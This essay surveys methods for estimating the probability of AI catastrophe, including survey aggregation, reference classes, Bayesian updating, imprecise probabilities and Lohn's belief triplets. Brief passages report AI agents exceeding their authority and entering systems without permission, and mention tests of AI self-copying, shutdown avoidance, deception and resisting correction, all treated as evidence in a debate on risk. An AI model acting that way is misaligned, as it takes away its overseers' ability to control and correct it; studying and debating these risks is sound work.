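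Karnofsky goes further in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, arguing that a 50% estimate based on weak evidence should count for less in a decision than one based on strong evidence, even if the person has already adjusted it towards a prior. This seems wrong for a single bet, because a 50% chance of winning is worth the same whether one knows the coin is fair or knows nothing about it. The strength of the evidence matters when a person can wait and learn more. An hour of research might move the weakly supported estimate to 10% or 90%, but it wouldn't change the estimate for a coin known to be fair.

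### Uncertainty about every premise

Another approach keeps the single chain but replaces each number with a range of plausible values. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, the health economist Bates applied this approach to Carlsmith's structure and concluded that the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was only about 1.6%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. He asked them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence and to give a probability for each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The typical answers, calculated as geometric means of the odds, multiply to 18.7%. When he asked directly about the whole catastrophe, the typical answer was similar, at 23.2%.

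He then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each one, his program picked somebody's answer to the first question at random, somebody else's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. He borrowed this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Around half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%.

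Many of the products are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise that. With six questions, an imaginary respondent has six chances to draw a low number. Bates infers that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that people who reason from a single best guess for each premise overestimate the danger.

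The critics objected mainly to his choice of average. One commenter offered a game with two coins, in which you win if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%. These are equally likely, so your credence in winning should be their ordinary mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

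The mean is higher than the median in the same way whenever a distribution has a long tail of high values. The median describes the typical possibility, but a single credence has to be the mean, because a small chance of a very high risk adds to the total risk. In the shrinkage example, the log-scale centres correspond to medians, and the means are higher. The reader's prior has a median of 0.1% but a mean of about 1%. After the four-step argument, the median is 1.7% and the mean is nearly 5%. After the sixteen-step argument, they are 0.3% and 1.9%. If the spread represents the reader's uncertainty about what the evidence supports, he should state the mean.

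The ordinary mean of the results in Bates's simulation is about 9.6%. Multiplying the ordinary average answers to the six questions gives nearly the same figure, 9.7%, without the simulation, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the answers are independent. The 5,000 runs show how widely the results spread, but they don't by themselves make catastrophe less likely.

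A person's answers at different steps may not be independent either. One commenter imagined two respondents, one who gives 10% at all six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program creates imaginary respondents by choosing each step's answer at random from these two, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of them give 10% at some steps and 99% at others. If the original two differ because one of them understands AI better, no such mixed view is likely to be right.

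Bates replied that the correlations among his respondents were mostly small. When he multiplied each person's own six answers, without shuffling, the results were nevertheless higher:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

He considered this a tolerable error in a subject where estimates differ by factors of ten or more. But a reader who treats the respondents as rival hypotheses, as the linear pool does, should use the 17.3%, which is very close to the 18.7% that Bates set out to correct. The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. When he removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, it rose to about 7%.

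Bates cared more about the spread than the average. He compared it to buying a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. The overall risk hasn't changed, but it now makes sense to find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. For AI, he thought it would be most useful to find out whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. The experts in his survey also differed most from everyone else on this question. Their typical probability that such a system would succeed was 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group.

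The risk to the house depends on who the electrician was, and the builder knows how each answer affects it. A survey that collects only a single probability from each person contains nothing equivalent. One respondent may say 50% because she thinks our survival depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another may say 50% because he thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Only the second thinks there is a good chance the world is already safe, but the survey would record the same answer from both.

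## Whether present evidence can fix the number

The builder in Bates's example knows how often each electrician's houses catch fire because he has seen many houses, but nobody has seen many civilisations build advanced AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability must be based on past cases or theory, and that estimates of extinction by AI are based on neither.

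### Past cases and theory

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to an event to estimate its probability. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

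Theory can sometimes replace past cases, as with an asteroid big enough to end civilisation. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend the pattern to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests, combined with some physics, show how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an attempt to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. That estimate rests on much shakier assumptions, and even a correct one wouldn't help predict whether people would lose control of the AI.

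Recent work hasn't established a probability of AI catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways by which AI might cause one, but the scores have, in its words, "no calibrated mapping" to a probability. Deriving a probability would require an explicit probabilistic model and evidence for it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that regulators of medicines or workplaces usually know which harms to look for, whereas people haven't yet imagined many of the harms that AI might do.

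Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks become rarer at a regular rate. Extending that trend to the death of every human gives a chance of extinction by terrorism of about three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude in the death toll and the extension covers another seven. If the trend bent down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

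Estimates of the risk of extinction by asteroid also have a gap, because nobody has data on whether people could deflect a large asteroid. But extinction by asteroid can't be more probable than a large impact, so the impact data still set a very low ceiling. The equivalent ceiling for AI is the probability that people build powerful systems. Many sceptics now put that at about 90%, so it rules out only estimates higher than that.

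Another difference, according to a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI risk has no baseline in which nobody acts to reduce it. We can estimate the danger from asteroids or a warming climate by assuming that nobody does anything about it, but companies try to make their AI systems controllable as part of making a product that works.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

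We can classify any event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. This is the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects not only frequencies but also the other main interpretations of probability, including probability as degree of belief. If AI is one more invention, and a thousand earlier inventions did not end humanity, a 0.1% probability of catastrophe looks reasonable. If AI is the arrival of a more intelligent species, the extinction of many large mammals after people reached their continents suggests a far higher one.

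A person who asks only that her probabilities be coherent can ignore the problem, since 10% and 0.1% can both be coherent. But then she can't explain to anyone else why hers is 10% and not 0.1%. To explain it by comparison with other cases, she has to choose which cases to use.

Philip Tetlock, whose research led to superforecasting, thinks that events that seem unique usually have useful comparisons. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he says that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but say that extinction by AI is much further from anything familiar than his examples are.

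They are probably right about extinction as a whole, but some parts of the question have many precedents. Companies have often released products that their own engineers thought unsafe, and governments have often tried to ban dangerous technologies, with mixed success. These cases could inform Carlsmith's premises about incentives and about how people respond to accidents, but not the premise about what objectives a trained system ends up with.

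The choice of class also becomes easier when someone makes many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*. An insurer with a million customers can compare its forecasts with results for young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, and correct any that are wrong. The paper concludes that statistical tools still can't solve the problem for an individual case, and AI catastrophe is an individual case.

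Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Some people object that nobody knows enough about AI to name a figure. He answers that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. He thinks the right probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know what the 50% is based on can ask.

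His other main argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment. Their forecasts are well calibrated, and other good forecasters would give a similar number. Their number rises and falls with the news in ways most people find sensible. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. Alexander thinks we may as well call such a number the chance of impeachment.

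This argument is convincing for impeachment, but p(doom) has hardly any of the properties that made the 17% informative. Nobody has checked whether people who give 17% to catastrophes of this kind are calibrated. Good forecasters haven't converged, and they often disagree about whether a piece of news should raise or lower the number. So Alexander shows that probabilities of unique events can be informative, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept, but he leaves open whether p(doom) is.

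He grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly. He writes that someone who knew nothing would say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. A person's probability is the estimate they reach after weighing such considerations.

A probability chosen out of modesty can still be far from the truth. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because being 99% sure of anything would seem arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is about 700 times too high. A geologist could correct Ed, but nobody can do the same for someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance out of modesty.

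A Metaculus staff member, writing in a personal capacity, answered Narayanan and Kapoor with an example of forecasting in a confusing and unusual situation. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's estimate was 34% within a few days, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still explaining why there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The staff member argues that a changing estimate is useful because it shows how the evidence is building up, and also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast when they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

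That last point seems fair, since one can't compare two risks without some idea of their size. The Ukraine case is less helpful, because everyone agreed that more troops on the border made an invasion more likely, and the question was settled within three months.

### What would show that 30% was wrong

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) contrasts this estimate, which anyone could check against the next year's records, with p(doom). A 30% chance of AI catastrophe is consistent with the catastrophe happening or not happening. The essay concludes that no outcome could show such an estimate to be wrong, and that a claim that can't be wrong about the world gives no information about it.

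The outcome of a single event can't refute any probability between 0 and 100%. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day will prove her wrong. So the objection can't rest on this alone, or it would rule out weather forecasts too.

A single outcome can count against a forecast without refuting it. If one forecaster thinks catastrophe by some date is almost impossible and another gives it a 95% chance, reaching that date safely favors the first by about 20 to 1, because the second gave that outcome only a 5% chance. The ratio is about 3.3 to 1 against someone who said 70%, and 1.4 to 1 against someone who said 30%. A safe outcome is therefore much stronger evidence against extreme pessimism than against moderate worry. The test also needs a date, which many people who state a p(doom) don't give.

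Weather forecasters have a long record of forecasts and outcomes, but nobody has one for p(doom). If the catastrophe were extinction, such a record could only contain survivals, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

Cosmos Institute describes another difference, which seems the most serious. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody knew what share of infected people would die, but doctors could count hospital admissions and severe cases. Epidemiologists had models that connected those counts to deaths, so anyone who put the fatality rate at 10% when it was nearer 1% would soon have learned they were wrong. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives users in laboratory tests or how often a safety technique fails, but they have no tested model that connects those measurements to the probability of extinction.

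The essay recommends testing conjectures that could turn out to be false. Researchers might predict that a certain way of training will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models above some level of ability will resist correction, and then test the prediction. Many already work like this. But these results can't simply replace a probability of catastrophe. If the models do resist correction, a legislator will want to know how much more worried to be. That depends on the likelihood ratio of the result, which the experiment doesn't provide.

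### Worldviews that fit the same past

The LessWrong post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) accepts Bayes' rule and degrees of belief, and asks whether an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the right number. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits move everyone towards the same answer.

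Suppose that on one worldview, training produces systems that will eventually turn on people, and on another, companies and governments keep fixing problems as they arise. If everything that has happened so far is equally likely under both, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no amount of such evidence will move a reader from his prior.

Econometricians call this situation partial identification. Suppose a town asks 100 households whether they have a smoke alarm, and 60 reply, 30 of them saying yes. The 40 that didn't reply could all have one or all lack one, so the true share is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Asking 100,000 households would leave a range just as wide if 40% of them didn't reply. To get a single figure, you need an assumption about the households that didn't reply, and different assumptions give different figures from the same data. Similarly, the evidence about AI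 so far may rule out some probabilities of catastrophe but leave a wide range, and where a person's number falls within it would depend on her worldview.

In the formal version, each worldview is a programming language, and an explanation's prior probability halves for every extra binary digit needed to write it in that language. If the story in which AI turns on people is ten digits shorter than the safe story in one language and ten digits longer in another, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of AI turning on people in the first language and about 1,000 to 1 against it in the second. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how far apart the odds can be, but that limit may be too loose to be useful.

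A commenter objected that the everyday world contains more than enough information about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question of AI. The commenter compared this to a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose intelligent inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be crazy for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable, since they understand physics and can work out what will happen.

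The post's author agreed about the meteor. The collision would be new to the planet, but the inhabitants would already have tested the laws behind it on other objects. With AI, people disagree about which mechanism is at work. More facts about algorithms and politics won't help if both worldviews predict them equally well.

This answer drops the idea that novelty alone makes a probability arbitrary, which seems right. The argument then depends on the claim that the rival worldviews predict the same observations. He defends this claim by saying that such theories are modular, so one can attach either ending to whatever account of the present works best. But explaining a surprising observation afterwards doesn't remove the evidence it provides against a worldview. If the worldview implied a 10% chance of the observation beforehand and its rival implied 50%, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in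 the rival's favor.

### How much the formal argument proves

By Bayes' rule, people's probabilities stay close to their priors if the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. The post's main theorem, which is about averages over many models, also assumes a ratio close to 1, but the mathematics doesn't show that this condition holds for AI. The post also makes an awkward choice of example in contrasting Yudkowsky, who likens advanced AI to an incoming asteroid, with Bostrom, who likens it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. As the post acknowledges in a footnote, Bostrom's analysis considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without choosing one, so the two differ mainly about how to make the decision.

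A thousand years of safe AI would be strong evidence against most kinds of pessimism, contrary to the claim that it would leave priors untouched. If a worldview implies a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so safety for that long would all but refute it. The only exception is a worldview in which the danger is always postponed, and few people who state a p(doom) hold one.

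The post also argues that new evidence may drive people apart. Suppose a model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in common software. One person concludes that AI is outrunning our ability to control it. Another expects the scare to wake governments up in time, and becomes less worried. This can certainly happen between two coherent people who expect different reactions from governments. The post then treats the gap between them as a random walk, in which some observations widen it by a step and the rest narrow it. If more than half of them widen it, the two people may never agree. If a share q below one half does so, the expected number of observations before they agree is

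(size of the gap in steps) ÷ (1 − 2q)

For a gap of ten steps, the wait is 50 observations when q is 40% and 500 when q is 49%. It gets long as q approaches one half, though it doesn't grow faster than exponentially, as the post says. More importantly, q is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for AI.

The post's last formal claim is that any computer program which sorts simulated futures into doom and not doom must sort some of them wrongly. This is because doom is defined as "permanent loss of humanity's potential", which means that after some moment recovery never comes, and no finite observation can confirm a "never". The claim is correct for a loss with no time limit, but people can still give probabilities to events that they could never confirm. For example, someone might be 99% sure that a lost language will never be spoken again. The claim also doesn't apply if the event has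 a deadline, as in "AI kills most people by 2036".

So the conditional claim about priors is sound, but whether it applies to AI is an empirical question. The post's practical advice, which follows from the conditional claim, is that people with rival worldviews should look for an event that would have to come before a catastrophe and agree in advance whether it would raise or lower their probabilities of catastrophe. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources.

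### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what people had authorised. Some got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. Many people took this as evidence for the pessimists. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable such incidents were under each worldview. The figures below are only illustrations.

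| Worldview | Chance of such incidents by 2026 | Evidence for the first view over this one |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems pursue their goals past the limits people set, and will end up out of control | 90% | – |
| AI systems mostly do what their users want | 15% | 6 to 1 |
| Careless companies let capable software cause trouble, then fix it | 75% | 1.2 to 1 |

An optimist who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should raise it to about 5.7% if his optimism is of the second kind, but only to 1.2% if it is of the third. The incidents therefore count against the view that AI systems would simply do as they were told, but are weak evidence about whether people will keep correcting the systems that don't. Details of the incidents could change this, because an agent that hid its actions or resisted being stopped would fit the first view better than one that strayed past weak security.

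The same incidents can bear on different steps of an argument in opposite directions. Suppose they lead a reader of Carlsmith's report to raise premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 60%. She also lowers premise 5, that the problem grows until humanity has lost power, from 40% to 30%, because the incidents came early and people noticed them. Her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 5.8%. A friend who accepts only the first change gets 7.7%, and another who accepts only the second gets 3.9%. The two friends seem to read the incidents in opposite ways, but they can say exactly which premises they disagree about, which the picture of a random walk leaves out.

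A weakness of all these likelihoods is that they were chosen after the event, when it is easy to feel that one's own view predicted it. People who publish a p(doom) hardly ever publish how likely such incidents would be if their own view were true, or if a rival view were. The closest thing to an advance commitment comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, where both sides recorded how much their estimates would change in response to tests of whether an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the AIs in these incidents exceeded their authority, which is milder than evading shutdown, so neither side is obliged to change its estimate by the amount it recorded.

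In an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith listed things a sceptic might expect to see, such as another slump in AI progress and no signs of deception or of systems cheating on the measures used to score them. A sceptic who had accepted that list would now have somewhat weaker grounds for doubt. Carlsmith is equally critical of pessimists who make no firm predictions about what will happen before the disaster and then claim credit for whatever goes wrong. He recalls one who would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

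A pessimist can't coherently treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence that catastrophe is coming unless she would have treated its absence as evidence against it. Suppose she puts catastrophe at 50%, and gives such behaviour a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Seeing it should raise her estimate to 60%, but not seeing it should have lowered her estimate to 20%. If she doesn't count good behaviour against her view, because she believes dangerous systems would behave perfectly until they could win, then she can't count bad behaviour in its favour.

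### Moving before the evidence arrives

People often say that a rational person can't predict which way new evidence will move her. Carlsmith shows that this is a mistake. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to open a newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise to 100%. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the average of the two is the 99% she has already. The rule is that a credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later:

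credence now = P(evidence appears) × credence if it appears + P(it doesn't) × credence if it doesn't

In Carlsmith's example, you are 80% sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, you will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Many people in this position would give a number much closer to 10%, because the model doesn't exist yet and nothing feels frightening.

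He thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if advanced systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure implied.

The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If there were more than a 1 in x chance that your credence would one day be x times as high, that possibility alone would bring your expected future credence above your present one. So nobody at 1% should think it more than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. Thorstad's probability for Carlsmith's argument was 0.00002%, so he should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will ever see evidence that takes him to 0.2%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that they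 will ever drop to 99%.

People can easily break this rule without noticing. In the reply from the Metaculus staff member, a sceptic puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, the sceptic's current estimate should be at least ten times as high.

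A credence may still be likely to rise. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. Most likely you will see no sign, and your 8% will become 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive and probably be safe is in a similar position, and should expect to get slightly more worried before getting less worried. If your estimate jumped from 8% to 50% when you saw no sign, that would show the 8% was wrong to begin with, unless something else had happened on the way.

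The rule applies only to future reactions that you would trust. A person who is afraid of flying knows she will feel that a crash is likely once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to think so now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self about AI because he will have seen more by then. A reader who expects evidence from the next few years to raise his probability should raise it now, but not if he only expects a more lifelike AI voice to frighten him.

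## Stating ignorance and deciding under it

A reader who has weighed everything he knows about AI may settle on a 10% probability of catastrophe. An insurer that has studied thousands of young drivers may also give one of them a 10% chance of crashing this year. The reader knows far less than the insurer about what his estimate depends on, even though the numbers are the same.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people know the probabilities, as insurers do, from "uncertainty", where they don't. AI catastrophe is uncertain in his sense. People still have to act, so they need a way to state how little they know and a rule for deciding anyway.

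### What one number hides

Many people care whether they know a probability, even when only a dollar is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow, but you don't know how many of each. You can choose a ticket that pays a dollar if you draw red or one that pays a dollar if you draw blue. Many people choose red. You then choose between a ticket that pays for red or yellow and one that pays for blue or yellow. Many of the people who chose red now choose blue or yellow, because they know exactly 60 marbles would win.

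No set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, then

choosing red over blue means r > b

choosing blue or yellow over red or yellow means b + y > r + y, so b > r

Someone who gave each colour a probability of one third would have no preference in either case. People who choose as Ellsberg described seem to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Some economists think they are instead applying a sensible suspicion from ordinary life, where anyone who offers you a bet may have rigged it. Some later experiments found the pattern less often than earlier ones did.

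John Maynard Keynes, also writing in 1921, distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose an inspector has tested 1,000 smoke alarms of one model and found 100 faulty, while a colleague has tested ten and found one faulty. Both estimate that 10% are faulty. If each then finds one more faulty alarm on the next test, the inspector's estimate rises to 101/1,001, or 10.1%, but the colleague's rises to 2/11, or 18%.

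Philosophers say that the inspector's credence is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would move it less. Resilience usually grows with weight, but it also depends on what someone expects to learn. Suppose Priya and Tom both put AI catastrophe at 20%. Priya expects the next few years of safety tests to leave her between 18% and 22%. Tom thinks there is a two in three chance that the tests will lower his credence to 5% and a one in three chance that they will raise it to 50%. Weighted by their chances, his possible later credences average 20%, so he is coherent, but a listener who heard only "20%" from each of them would not know how differently they expect to react.

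### Giving a range

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should have an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities rather than a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise probability and updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", not just a concession to human limits. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives an example of such evidence. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone, however clever they are or however long they think, should give a probability of 54% rather than 18% or 91% that the next object will be toothpaste.

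A range also allows a person to be undecided between two options without thinking them equally good. If you think two holidays are equally good, $10 off one of them should decide the matter, but it may not if you can't compare them. Someone undecided between a strict AI law and a mild one may likewise remain undecided after learning that the strict law is slightly cheaper than she thought.

If a range of probabilities is too wide, however, evidence can't change it. Suppose the range contains every probability above 0 and below 100%. A finding that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't multiplies the odds for each probability by ten. But for every probability in the range, some lower one rises to take its place, so the range stays the same and no finding can ever narrow it. To learn anything about AI, a person has to begin by ruling out some probabilities, which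 reopens the dispute about priors.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences, because nobody has a good account of how to act on them. He imagines someone offered two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather in between.

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Worth taking if the chance of rain is |
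|---|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to reject both. Anyone with a precise probability will take at least one, since bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. But suppose her credence in rain is a range from 10% to 80%. A permissive rule allows her to choose any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. She may then reject bet A because the chance of rain could be 80%, reject bet B because it could be 10%, and end up with nothing.

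Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The bettor could bet as if the chance were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but then she has a precise betting price and the range seems to serve no purpose. Or her range could narrow whenever she acts, but then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. Or she could be required to take bet B once she has rejected bet A. Elga replies that the bettor cares only about money, and bet B offers the same money whether or not she was ever offered bet A.

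Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga has shown a problem only for permissive rules. He also points out that someone who knows that bet B is coming should allow for it when she considers bet A. Suppose she judges each option by its worst expected result over her range of probabilities. If she has taken bet A, she will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, while bet A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. If she has rejected bet A, she will reject bet B too, because on its own it could have an expected value as low as −$7.50. Looking ahead, she sees that taking bet A leads to $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing, so she takes both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable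 series of choices.

These replies seem to answer the example, but they leave open which rule to use, and that matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a person's range for catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 40%, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would. Under the permissive rule she may buy the precaution or not, since it is worth buying at 40% but not at 0.1%. Under the worst-case rule she has to buy it. She can express her ignorance more honestly with a range than with a single number, but two people with the same range can still disagree about what to do.

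Elga argues that each rational person has a precise credence, but not that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one. Even if he is right, one reader could have a credence of exactly 2% and another exactly 20%.

### The half-seen die

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a different way to state ignorance. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and wrote the brief for policymakers. He asks them to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and to say how likely a star is.

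One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Two sides are known to be blank, so the other four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. These terms come from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

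Lohn would have experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). He writes them as a triplet, [C, N, I], and calculates the rest:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The next three rows of the table show ways to interpret an expert who says "25%".

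| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant and has mostly found reasons to expect safety. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker would probably want to fund research after hearing from the second expert, who reports 99.6% ignorance, but would have less reason to do so after hearing from the first, who reports no ignorance.

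Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose typical probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would see equally little evidence for catastrophe and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened. The two groups started from different observations about the past, so each probably thought it had positive evidence. But nobody asked them questions that would settle it.

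The table also shows a problem with the probability formula. Lohn suggests that some people who say "25%" mean their Belief and see no evidence on the other side, which gives [0.25, 0, 0.75]. His formula would turn this into a probability of 100%. It would also turn [0.001, 0, 0.999] into 100%, so an expert with one weak reason for worry and no evidence against it would count as certain of catastrophe.

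This happens because the formula assumes that what the expert doesn't know resembles what she does know. That assumption is fairly sensible for the hidden sides of a die, but much less so for AI. If you instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, [0.25, 0, 0.75] becomes 62.5% and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes 49.9%. So whether an expert who says "25%" could have the second triplet depends on how she filled in what she didn't know.

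### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn's method can also combine estimates from several experts. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The combined estimate depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the rest is all ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither has any evidence of safety, so combining their evidence raises Belief to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32% and leaves Plausibility at 100%.

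If the rest is all certainty that no catastrophe will occur, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and they partly conflict:

both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both support safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Multiplying the two experts' odds, the rule that Easwaran and colleagues call Upco, gives the same answer. A rule by the computer scientist Ronald Yager counts the conflict as ignorance instead and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

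In a third version, an analyst considers each expert 30% reliable, so multiplies the certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. This turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

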